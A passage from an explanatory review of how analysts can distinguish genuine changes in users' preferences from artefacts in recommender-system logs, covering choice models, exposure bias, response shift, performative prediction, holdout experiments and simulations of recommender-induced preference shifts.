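| Accounts | New accounts, or many that share devices or addresses | Long-standing accounts change too |
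| Range | Only the targeted items gain or lose | Similar items move in the same direction |
| Other behaviour | Clicks or ratings change, but reading time and purchases do not | Several kinds of behaviour change together |

None of these is conclusive alone. A major news story can change thousands of genuine readers' clicks within an hour, and a careful operator can vary a bot's timing and wording. Fans who organise to rate a singer's new album may all be rating it honestly, but their campaign has changed who rates, so it counts as changed activity.

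Filters can introduce errors. Barbosa and colleagues removed Reddit accounts with names typical of bots, which would miss any bot with an ordinary name. They also found that one "author" with millions of comments was the label Reddit gives to all deleted accounts. An analyst comparing January with June should apply the same filter to both months, then repeat the comparison with a stricter one. If removing a small set of suspicious accounts eliminates the fall in clicks, those accounts need investigating before anyone retrains the recommender. If the fall persists among long-standing readers whose identity the service has confirmed, false feedback is a much less likely explanation.

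## Changes in what was offered and in what a response means

Even when the same person is using the app and her tastes haven't changed, she can open fewer long articles because the app now shows different items beside them. The meaning of her clicks and ratings can also change.

### How rivals change a choice

Economists often describe a choice among several options with the logit model. It gives each option a weight that reflects how much the person likes it, and the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total weight:

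P(option) = weight of the option / total weight of all the options shown

Suppose a long article has a weight of 6 and the other items on the screen have a combined weight of 9. The reader opens the article 6/15 = 40% of the time. If the app adds a short video with a weight of 5, the article's share falls to 6/20 = 30%. The original weights haven't changed, and she would still rank those items as before.

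The weights come from a theory of choice that Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) set out in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*. On each occasion, an option's utility is a fixed part, V, plus a random part that covers what the analyst cannot observe. The person picks the option with the highest utility. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities take the form above, with each weight equal to e^V.

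A log that records only the long article and whether the reader opened it cannot distinguish a new rival from a loss of interest. Her click rate would also be 30% if the rivals had stayed the same and the article's weight had fallen from 6 to about 3.9. A log of every item shown and every click can separate the two, because the model predicts that a new video takes the same proportion of clicks from every other item. In January, the long article and its rivals received 40% and 60% of the clicks. If the video is the only change, they should receive 30% and 45% in June, which is still a ratio of two to three. Shares of 25% and 50% would suggest that her tastes had changed.

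That prediction assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on a third. This assumption often fails in practice. If the new video is nearly identical to one already on the screen, it may take most of its clicks from that video and leave the long article close to 40%. An analyst who expected 30% could wrongly conclude that the reader had come to like long articles more.

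Even without near-duplicates, the answer depends on the shape of the random part. Krause and Oosterhuis compare the logit with the exponomial model, in which weak options lose proportionally more to a new rival than strong ones do:

| Options shown | Model | Strong item | Weak item | New item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Either | 88.1% | 11.9% | |
| Three | Logit | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| Three | Exponomial | 70.2% | 5.3% | 24.5% |

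If people follow the exponomial model but the analyst assumes the logit model, the weak item's drop to 5.3% instead of 9.0% looks like a loss of interest. Krause and Oosterhuis propose learning both the preferences and the shape of the random part from the data. On synthetic datasets, their method recovered preferences reliably, while models with a fixed shape did so only when the shape was right. Their method still assumes the random parts are independent, so it does not solve the twin-video problem.

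### What the log has to contain

To correct for the options users were offered, an analyst needs to know what those options were. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), a literature review, uses the term "impressions" for the items shown on a user's screen. The list of impressions has to cover the whole screen, which the recommendation log that Park audited did not.

The log also needs each item's position, because people look at some places more than others. A common model, used in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025), multiplies two probabilities:

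P(click) = P(the item is relevant to the user) × P(the user looks at that position)

If half of readers find an article relevant and 80% look at the top position, 40% click on it there. If the article is in a position that only 60% look at, 30% click on it.

Estimating how often people look at each position usually requires showing the same item in several positions. If one article is always first and another always second, the analyst cannot tell whether the first gets more clicks because it is better or because it is higher. Models that describe items by shared features, such as length and topic, can sometimes work without this variation. In simulations, *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) found that such models recovered the position effects even from a fixed ranking, but only when their assumptions about users' behaviour were correct. When those assumptions were wrong, the error grew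 as the ranking became less random.

The third thing to record is the probability with which the system showed each item. Suppose an app has equal numbers of politics fans, who click on a certain long article 60% of the time, and sports fans, who click 20% of the time. In January it shows the article to 50% of politics fans and 10% of sports fans, and in June it reverses those figures. With 100 fans of each kind, the results are:

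| | Showings | Clicks | Click rate | Click rate after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 politics, 10 sports | 30 + 2 | 53% | 40% |
| June | 10 politics, 50 sports | 6 + 10 | 27% | 40% |

The weighted rate counts each showing in inverse proportion to its probability, so a showing with a 10% chance counts ten times and one with a 50% chance counts twice. This gives the click rate the article would have had if everyone had seen it. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains that known probabilities are useful because, when the system itself randomises what it shows, nothing unrecorded can influence who sees what. The method fails for items that some users had no chance of seeing. Few public logs include the necessary probabilities. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) describes one with about 26 million impressions that records the probability of showing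 each item in its position.

### Exposure and popularity

Users can respond only to what a system shows them, a problem that *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls exposure bias.

Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024) measured this bias with human choices in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*. Participants each made 40 choices from sets of four educational courses. The researchers then built pairs of datasets that differed only in how often certain courses appeared, or in which other courses appeared beside them. When some courses appeared 3.2 times as often, conventional recommendation models ranked them up to 17 places too high in a list of 50. Changing whether the courses beside them were popular or unpopular moved the estimated ranks by eight to ten places. Choice models that took the whole set into account showed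 almost no bias of either kind. The researchers chose the amount of overexposure themselves, so the experiment does not show how large the bias is on a real service.

A short-video platform occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these random insertions with the platform's ordinary recommendations over the same 17 days, for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio was 0.336 for ordinary recommendations and 0.133 for random insertions. If a service switched from random to personalised recommendations, its average watch ratio could therefore more than double without any change in users' tastes.

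Zhang and colleagues applied Kitagawa's decomposition to the videos within each category. They attributed about 27% of the average gap to the recommender showing some videos more often than others, and 73% to people watching the same video for longer when the recommender had chosen it. The recommender may have matched videos to the right viewers or put them in better places. The analysis could not separate these explanations because the log does not record the position or the video that the random one replaced. The gaps were fairly stable, and using each category's gap from late April to correct the ordinary averages for early May reduced the average error from 0.185 to 0.025. Occasional random insertions can therefore be used to check an ordinary log.

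Popularity affects the record because recommenders show popular items more often and because people may choose an item that others have chosen. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Collaborative Filtering to Popularity Distribution Shift*, try to split each user's behaviour into a stable preference for an item's properties, such as a film's director, and a changeable response to its popularity. Their model assumes the two are independent. That is reasonable if someone watches a hit film to join a conversation at work, but not if the film gives her a lasting taste for the director.

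### The Netflix ratings of 2004

Measurement change occurs when the same preference produces a different recorded response than before. A service can cause it by changing what counts as a click, as YouTube did with views, and users can cause it by changing how they answer.

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, studied more than 100 million film ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In early 2004, the average rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren considered three explanations:

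1. Netflix had become better at matching people with films they would like, through better recommendations or a better interface.
2. People had begun to give higher ratings in general, perhaps because the labels beside the stars had changed. If five stars had once meant "superb movie" and now meant "loved it", the same enjoyment would earn more stars.
3. Most customers in the data first rated a film in 2004 or later, and these newcomers may have been less demanding than the early adopters.

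The third explanation was easy to reject, because customers who had been rating films since before 2003 showed the jump too. To examine the other two, Koren used a model that divides each predicted rating into a baseline and an interaction. The baseline is the overall average, adjusted for how highly the film is usually rated and how generously the customer usually rates. If the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more and Joe usually gives 0.3 less, the baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. The interaction is the amount the model adds or subtracts for how well the film suits that particular customer.

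The interaction part rose steadily from early 2004, which fits gradually improving matches. The baseline part jumped once, at about the same time as the raw ratings, which fits a change in how people used the scale. The labels were only a hypothesis, and Koren had no information about what Netflix had changed. More generous use of the scale and greater enjoyment of films in general would both raise the baseline, so the model cannot separate them. But a sudden jump is easier to explain by a change to the service than by half a million customers starting to enjoy films more at once.

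Ratings also rose with a film's age, and the same method suggested that selection was the cause. Koren looked only at films whose first rating was at least 1,500 days old, so that all the ratings came after the jump. The interaction still rose with age, but the baseline did not. Koren interprets this to mean that people will watch a new film even if it does not suit them but choose an old one more carefully. A film's average rating can therefore rise for years while each viewer's opinion of it stays the same.

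### Response shift

Medical researchers have studied changing scales for decades, because patients with serious illnesses sometimes report a stable or improving quality of life. They call the phenomenon response shift. According to Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Sprangers and Schwartz defined it as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, with three possible causes:

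- **Recalibration** is a change in the person's internal standard. A man rates his back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After a kidney stone teaches him what severe pain is like, he rates the same back pain 3.
- **Reprioritisation** is a change in the importance of the parts that make up the whole. After a car crash leaves a woman with lasting difficulty moving, friendships may matter more to her quality of life than physical ability.
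- **Reconceptualisation** is a change in what the person takes the concept to include. After depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health when they previously thought of it as physical.

Recalibration is measurement change alone. The man would still choose less back pain over more, and would make the same trade-offs as before.

Reprioritisation is normally a change of preference. Suppose a reader scores a news app 8 for variety and 4 for depth. If she weights them equally, her overall rating is 6. If depth later makes up three quarters of her judgement, the rating drops to 5, although the app is the same. She would once have been indifferent between this app and one with the scores reversed, and now she prefers the other. The crash example is less clear, because the woman's circumstances changed along with her priorities.

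Reconceptualisation changes the question a person is answering. Someone who starts to count exhaustion as part of mental health may give a lower score without wanting anything different. In practice, it is hard to separate from reprioritisation. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 interview studies and found that the two often occurred together. In one study of stem cell transplant patients, 16 (57%) said that different things now mattered to their quality of life. Many cared less about work, money and a tidy home, and more about family and friends. Fifteen had also changed their idea of a good quality of life, for example by judging themselves "good for their age". A patient's answers can therefore reflect both a new scale and new preferences.

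*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies that had looked for response shift. Of these, 130 found at least some, but only 16% of the 4,868 separate effects examined showed it. Most median effects for recalibration were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small, and those for the other two forms rarely exceeded 0.15. Serious illness is a much greater upheaval than a few months of using an app, so these figures are weak evidence of how large such effects would be among an app's users.

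Some of the detection methods would work on a digital service. In a "then-test", people at the end of a study rate again how they were at the start. If the man with back pain now rates his earlier pain a 3, his scale has probably moved by two points, although he may also misremember the pain. Researchers can also ask people to rate the same written description, or vignette, at two times. A service could ask users to rate the same short film twice. Asking them to rank several films each time would be better still, because a harsher or more generous scale changes the scores but not the order.

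### Noise, selection and the free-choice experiment

People also give inconsistent answers when neither their scale nor their preferences have changed. Amatriain and colleagues asked people to rate the same films more than once and found that they often disagreed with their own earlier ratings. If each rating contains a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of half a star, about 16% of repeat ratings will differ from the first by a star or more.

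Averaging over many users removes most of this noise, unless the analyst selects cases in a way that depends on it. This selection problem may have affected the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Psychologists called this "spreading" and took it as evidence that choosing changes what people like, because people want to feel that they chose well.

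In 2010, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that spreading can appear even if preferences are fixed, because the choice reveals information that the first ratings missed. For example, a listener gives two songs a 5. Each rating is off by one point, with her true liking for each song equally likely to be 4 or 6. She chooses the song she truly likes more, or flips a coin if she likes them equally.

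| True liking of song A | True liking of song B | Liking of the chosen song | Liking of the rejected song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | | **5.5** | **4.5** |

If errors in the second ratings average out, the chosen song rises from 5 to 5.5 and the rejected one falls from 5 to 4.5. The ratings have spread by one point, although no preference has changed. A control group that rated the songs twice before choosing would show the same spread, even though their choice came too late to affect the ratings. Only a larger spread than the control group's would be evidence that choosing had an effect.

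The size of the artefact depends on how well choices reflect preferences. *When Flexibility Is Stable* summarises a reply in which Sagarin and Skowronski objected that Chen and Risen had treated the choice as a perfectly reliable measure. If the listener picks the song she likes more only three quarters of the time when they differ, the spread falls to half a point, and if she picks at random, it disappears. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical result was incorrect as stated, although a more limited version holds. The example above satisfies the extra assumptions needed, so the artefact is real in that case, but this does not show that all the spreading in earlier studies was an artefact.

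Better experiments use choices that cannot reveal what participants already liked. Sharot and colleagues led participants to believe that they were choosing when they were not, and the participants' later ratings still shifted towards the option they thought they had chosen. Risen and Chen accepted this design as a valid answer to their criticism. However, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic) tested the effect with real financial incentives and found no support for it. Choosing may change preferences in some settings, but the classic design cannot show by how much. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reports that researchers continued to publish studies with the classic design without addressing the problem.

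A music service could make the same mistake. Suppose its users rate a song higher after adding it to a playlist, and lower after passing it over for another. Choosing between the songs may have changed their tastes, or it may only have revealed which song they already liked more.

### Users who steer their recommendations

Users may also misrepresent what they like in order to influence what they see next. Suppose watching a cat video is worth 5 to someone, but she expects it to make her next ten recommendations worse by 1 each. She watches it if she considers only the present, but skips it if she plans ahead, because the expected loss of 10 exceeds the gain.

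*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do this. The two hypotheses were that what people do, if they plan ahead, should depend on how they believe the algorithm learns and on whether they believe their behaviour will affect later recommendations. Neither belief should matter to someone who only reacts to each song.

The researchers built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 participants in two five-minute sessions. They told a random half that the player would learn from their behaviour what music to recommend to them at the end, and the other half that it would learn what the general population likes. Before the second session, they randomly divided participants into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening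 time, and gave the third no information. The player chose songs at random throughout, so any difference between the groups had to come from what participants believed.

Both beliefs affected how participants behaved. Those who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked listening time. The first group gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes than the group given no information, and the second gave 3.0 fewer. Participants who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and clicked 6.9 more times on the player's other controls.

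Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot explain everything, because behaviour also changed in ways that the instructions never mentioned. For example, the group told about listening time used likes less, and participants who were promised recommendations clicked the other controls more. However, the information about the algorithm did not have a significantly larger effect on people who expected recommendations, which fits their account less well because these people had the most reason to adapt.

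In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering recommendations on the services they normally use, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied considerably between runs. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk music. Another avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that similar artists would not fill their feed.

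In a log, steering can look exactly like a change of preference. Suppose a listener reads that her music service now gives more weight to likes, and she stops pressing "like" on pop songs because she fears getting nothing else. The log then shows the same user responding differently to the same songs, in the same positions and beside the same alternatives. Neither following individual users nor keeping a perfect record of the options would distinguish this from a change of preference. She still enjoys pop as much as before, and her considered judgement of it is the same. She is less inclined to press the button because her beliefs about the service have changed, just as the diner's beliefs about the food changed after the health warning.

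Retraining on such data can mislead the service in either direction. If a new algorithm gets more likes, its developers may conclude that people prefer it, but users may be clicking "like" more often to correct recommendations they dislike. To check, the service could offer some listeners a session that it promises not to use for personalisation. If a listener goes back to liking pop in that session, she was probably steering. If she doesn't, her taste may have changed, or she may be steering out of habit, as Cen and colleagues suspected of some participants who expected no recommendations.

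## Measuring how far the system itself changed its users

If the news app's readers really have lost some of their taste for long articles, the app may have caused all of the loss, part of it or none. Induced change is the difference between two histories of the same people. In one, they spend January to June with the app's actual policy, the rule by which it chooses what to show. In the other, they spend the same months with a baseline, such as randomly chosen articles. If u is the strength of a reader's taste for long articles in June, then:

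induced change = u under the policy − u under the baseline

Only one of the two histories happens, so nobody can observe this difference for a single reader. An experiment can estimate the average difference over many readers, but opposite effects can cancel out. If the app strengthened the taste in half of its readers and weakened it equally in the rest, the average induced change would be zero.

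### How a policy shapes the data it learns from

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. It also mentions recommendations, which can shape people's preferences and thus what they consume.

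Ordinary machine learning assumes the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and responses that arises when the service uses a model with settings θ. Retraining then becomes a loop in which each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model produced.

Their simple biased-coin example translates easily to the news app. Suppose half of the readers are politics fans, who would click on 60% of politics articles if the app treated everyone alike. The app predicts each group's click rate and gives politics more prominence where the prediction is higher. This adds a quarter of the predicted departure from 50% to the fans' real click rate.

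| Round of training | Predicted click rate for politics fans | Resulting click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Limit | 63.3% | 63.3% |

At the limit, retraining no longer changes the model, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. The predictions match the log perfectly, but they caused 3.3 points of the click rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model.

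A stable model may not have the smallest possible error. In the example, a prediction of 70% would raise the real rate to 65%, so the prediction would be five points too high. Its average squared error would still be slightly lower than at the stable point, because more lopsided behaviour is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing behaviour steering, as opposed to learning.

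Retraining reliably settles only if the model's influence is weak enough that ε < γ/β. Otherwise it may never settle. Here ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the model's loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the loss's slope reacts to changed data. When the condition holds, each round of retraining shrinks the model's distance from the stable point to at most εβ/γ of its previous size. In the example, it shrinks to a quarter. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes later variants, including one that slows retraining to prevent large jumps and one that protects under-represented groups. These methods make the model stable, but it can still have a large effect on users.

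Performative prediction covers every way a model can alter its data, including ways that don't change users' preferences. For example, the extra clicks on politics might come entirely from its being placed more prominently on the page. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) therefore separates feedback that works by changing preferences from bias that arises even when preferences are fixed, as with the two film viewers whom a recommender came to treat as identical.

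The original theory also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever the service uses it. Slowly forming tastes would break this assumption. Readers who still like long articles in the first week of a short-article feed may have lost the habit of reading them by the sixth month. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions that relax the assumption, including one by Brown and colleagues that evaluates a model on the data produced after its effects have settled. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting performative drift in a data stream.

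### Why logs from one policy are not enough

Even a log of every prediction may not be enough to determine what effect the predictions had. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves this for a model that always makes the same prediction from the same input.

Suppose the news app gives each reader an interest score, uses the score as its predicted click rate, and displays long articles more prominently when the prediction is higher. Readers with a score of 60% click 60% of the time, and those with a score of 20% click 20% of the time. Clicks might depend on interest alone, or half on interest and half on the prediction, which affects clicks by changing how prominently the articles are displayed. The log fits both explanations because the score and the prediction are always equal.

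The two accounts imply different click rates under a new model that predicts 40% for everyone. The rates stay at 60% and 20% if only interest matters, but move to 50% and 30% if the prediction supplies half the effect. In the second case, a forecast based on the old log would be wrong by ten points, half the 20-point difference between the old and new predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show more generally that the extra squared error grows with the square of the predictions' influence and with the average squared distance between the two models' predictions.

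They also identify three situations in which a log can reveal the effect, provided that the service recorded its predictions:

- The system adds randomness to its predictions, so similar readers get different treatment.
- The predictions come in steps. If articles move to the top of the page at a score of 50%, readers at 49% and 51% are nearly alike but see different pages.
- The deployed model is much more complicated than the true relationship between inputs and responses, so its peculiarities can separate the effect of the prediction from that of the input.

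All three results assume that the predictions do not alter the distribution of inputs. A recommender usually violates this assumption over time, because its inputs include past clicks, which its earlier recommendations influenced. The results are therefore better suited to measuring how one recommendation affects one click than how months of recommendations affect users' tastes.

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, model consumption over time instead. They treat the platform as a controller that responds to what users consume, and show that, under certain assumptions, an analyst can use ordinary logs to estimate how far it steers consumption. Consumption has to vary for reasons outside the platform, and the platform has to respond to that variation. For example, an election might make some readers click on politics for a week, and the recommender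 might respond by showing them more of it. The analyst can then study what those readers consume afterwards, though this still measures consumption rather than preference.

### A holdout followed by the same items for everyone

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In January, the news app could randomly assign most readers to its ranked feed and the rest, called the holdout, to a baseline of randomly chosen articles. Before the groups separate, the app would show all readers the same randomly chosen articles for a short period, called a probe. It would run the same probe on both groups in June.

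| Group | Click rate on long articles in January's probe | Click rate in June's probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Holdout | 40% | 36% | −4 points |

The holdout fell four points without the ranked feed, perhaps because podcasts became more popular, so four of the ten points would have been lost anyway. The ranked feed induced the other six, relative to a baseline of random articles.

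Without the probe, the comparison would mix changes in the readers with differences in what they were seeing. In Zhang and colleagues' short-video data, people watched randomly inserted videos much less than recommended ones, and such a gap could appear on the first day, before anyone's tastes had time to change. Running the ranked feed for both groups in June would not solve the problem, because the feed would use their different histories to choose different items.

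The groups need to be large. With 10,000 readers in each and one long article per reader, the six-point estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points. With 500 in each, the margin is 5.8 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

Outside events that affect both groups equally cannot create a gap, but a measurement fault can still distort its size. If the app fails to record one click in four in June, the true rates are 40% and 48%, and the gap is eight points instead of the recorded six. The ranked-feed readers have then not changed since January, and the feed's effect would be that it kept their taste from growing as the other group's did.

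A real six-point gap could also have several causes. Readers of the ranked feed may want long articles less, or they may have learned to expect poor ones from this app. They may also be choosing articles to steer their recommendations, though promising not to use the probe for personalisation would discourage this. Researchers could survey readers about what they expect from the articles, then show everyone the same items for a month and repeat the probe to see whether the gap was only temporary. If the gap persists among readers with the same expectations, a change of preference becomes the more likely explanation.

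### Dropout, spillover and cost

Random assignment makes the groups comparable in January, but they may not stay comparable, because a feed of random articles is dull and more people may leave it than leave the ranked feed. Suppose neither policy affects anyone's tastes, and the average click rate on long articles in June would be 30% in both groups if everyone stayed. A fifth of the holdout leaves, and these readers would have clicked on only 6% of long articles. The rest of the holdout averages 36%, because (30 − 0.2 × 6) / 0.8 = 36. The probe measures the same six-point gap as before, although the induced change is zero.

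The app can reduce the problem by inviting the people who left to take part in the probe, perhaps for payment. If they do not respond, the analyst can still calculate the range of possible values for the induced change. The holdout's rate would be 28.8% if the missing fifth never clicked and 48.8% if they always did. If nobody left the ranked feed, the induced change is therefore between a rise of 1.2 points and a fall of 18.8 points. The range is wide because the analyst has assumed nothing about the people who left, and information about their earlier behaviour may justify a narrower one.

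Spillover occurs when the policy affects people in the holdout. A reader on the ranked feed may send short articles to a friend in the holdout, or one person's phone and laptop may be in different groups. Suppose the ranked feed lowers its own readers' click rate by nine points, and a third of that effect reaches the holdout. The probe then measures a gap of six points instead of nine. Assigning whole households or towns to the same group would prevent some spillover but leave fewer independent units to compare.

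Spillover through the supply of content is harder to prevent. If the ranked feed rewards short articles, journalists may write more of them, and both groups will see them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) similarly point out in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that an experiment that randomises users cannot measure how advertisers and publishers react.

Holdouts also cost money and give some people a worse service. If readers open 20 articles a week on the ranked feed and 12 in the holdout, an app with a holdout of 10,000 people loses about two million article openings in six months. Some large companies accept such losses. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* reports that Facebook runs thousands of experiments every day and keeps a holdout group out of all of them to measure their cumulative effect. The study used this holdout as a nine-year experiment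 on the welfare effects of advertising, so a company can maintain one for much longer than an ordinary product test.

### Learned blindness to advertisements at Google

Hohnhold and colleagues used a similar design on Google's search page to find out whether seeing ads changes people's willingness to click on later ones. They call a fall in willingness "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

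They randomly assigned cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a browser, and ran each experiment in three stages:

1. In a pre-period, both groups received the same treatment, which checked that they were comparable.
2. In the treatment period, usually about three months, one group received the ordinary advertisements, A, and the other a changed version, B.
3. In a post-period, both groups received the same treatment again. Any remaining difference had to come from their earlier experience.

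The researchers needed the last stage because the immediate effect of a change was often much larger than the learned effect. The immediate effect also varied with the season and other updates to the system, and they found it basically impossible to remove that variation with a statistical model.

A post-period gives no result until the treatment ends, so they added another comparison. Each day, they drew a fresh random sample of cookies from a large pool that normally received A, and showed that sample B for the day. Long-term members of the B group saw the same kind of page on the same day but had weeks of experience with it. The difference between the two groups therefore measured what users had learned so far.

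Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level in each of ten experiments that changed the number or ranking of advertisements. Exponential curves with a shared learning rate fitted the changes reasonably well. On such a curve, a short test can miss most of the change. If half of the remaining change happens each month, a three-month test captures about 88% of the total. If it takes six months for half of the change to happen, the same test captures only about 29%.

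Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on drove the effect. They measured quality by an ad's relevance and by the page it led to. Based on these findings, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 and cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years.

The study relied on cookies that survived for months, and people who keep cookies that long may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that this bias would not explain why the quality of advertisements predicts the effect so well. They also found stronger effects from stronger treatments, and ran controls in which no effect should appear. This is good evidence that a deployed system changed how people respond to the same page. It is weaker evidence of changed preferences, because people who see many irrelevant advertisements may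 simply learn that the next one is unlikely to be useful, which is a change in their beliefs rather than their tastes. The measurements also describe whole groups, so they do not show which individuals changed.

### Predicting a policy's influence before using it

Experiments measure an influence only after people have experienced it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating it beforehand from existing logs:

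1. Assume a choice model, which states how likely a person with given preferences is to choose each item on offer.
2. Train a neural network on past lists of items and choices. From a user's history, it estimates the preferences that would best explain the next choice under the choice model.
3. Simulate a new policy. The policy offers items, the network predicts a choice, and the program adds both to the history and repeats the process.
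4. Compare the resulting preferences with a baseline, using either the user's initial preferences or those that the user would develop under a random recommender.

The assumption in the first step is necessary because the log records choices but not preferences. Carroll and colleagues use a version of the logit model, which can be inaccurate when two options are nearly identical. They found that a moderately wrong choice model did little harm, and that a worse model also predicted held-out choices less accurately. Developers can therefore compare candidate models by their accuracy on held-out choices, although different preferences can still produce the same choices.

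The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they could know the true preferences only in a simulation. They represented each preference and each item as a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

They compared a myopic policy, which considers only immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. They also trained policies with a penalised objective, which gives equal weight to the chosen items' value under users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under a random recommender. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

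| Preferences used to value the items | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalised myopic | Penalised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty produced the most engagement, but the items had almost no value when judged by users' initial preferences. Adding the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the value by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. An ordinary engagement measure would have ranked the unpenalised policy first, because it reflects only what users want after the policy has influenced them.

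Much of this result comes from how Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users. Initial preferences clustered around 130 degrees. Users whose preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, which made high engagement easier to achieve there, especially at 270. At each step, users tended to adopt preferences they expected the coming items to satisfy, and they overestimated how common the most frequent items would remain. They also had to choose something from every list and could not leave.

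These settings explain why the reinforcement learning policy scores worse when measured against preferences under the random recommender than against initial preferences. Under the random recommender, preferences drifted mostly towards 80 degrees, while reinforcement learning drove them towards 270. An item at 270 degrees has a value of −0.77 to someone at 130 and −0.98 to someone at 80. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The simulation shows that their method can detect such a shift, but it does not estimate how often real recommenders cause one.

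The figures in the table also come from training and testing with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. A company would have only the network's estimates. When the researchers trained both reinforcement-learning policies on those estimates, the penalised one still did much better, with true totals across the three measures of 15.52 against 3.36. The network ranked the policies correctly but seriously underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one. It estimated that policy's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and its score measured against the random recommender at 1.48, when the true score was −1.83.

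This error could be larger with real logs, because few companies have data as varied as the 10,000 simulated histories that Carroll and colleagues used. In half of those histories, a policy chose at random among many kinds of list, and in the other half the policy did the same 80% of the time. Carroll and colleagues did not test the method on real users, whose preferences they expect to change in more complicated ways.

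### Later simulators and real data

Many simulators specify in advance how tastes change. *T-RECS* (2021) has an option that rotates a user's preference profile towards each item the user chooses. Simulations with this rule can show how quickly a given policy would narrow people's tastes, but the effect of choices on tastes is built into the rule. Other simulators keep preferences fixed. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera doubt that this is realistic for children, who are still developing.

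Even fixed tastes can produce what looks like drift. Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Drift*, simulated 2,000 users and labelled each item "harmful" or "neutral". Three settings govern each choice:

- Resistance is the probability that a user ignores the recommendations and chooses from the whole catalogue.
- Inertia is the probability that a user who consults the recommendations follows the system's scores instead of personal taste.
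- Randomness is the probability that a user who ignores the recommendations picks an item by accident or for some outside reason.

Each user made 100 choices, and the program repeated the process 50 times. One measure of drift is the change in the harmful share of a user's history. If 2 of a user's first 20 items and 30 of the next 100 were harmful, the share rose from 10% to about 27%.

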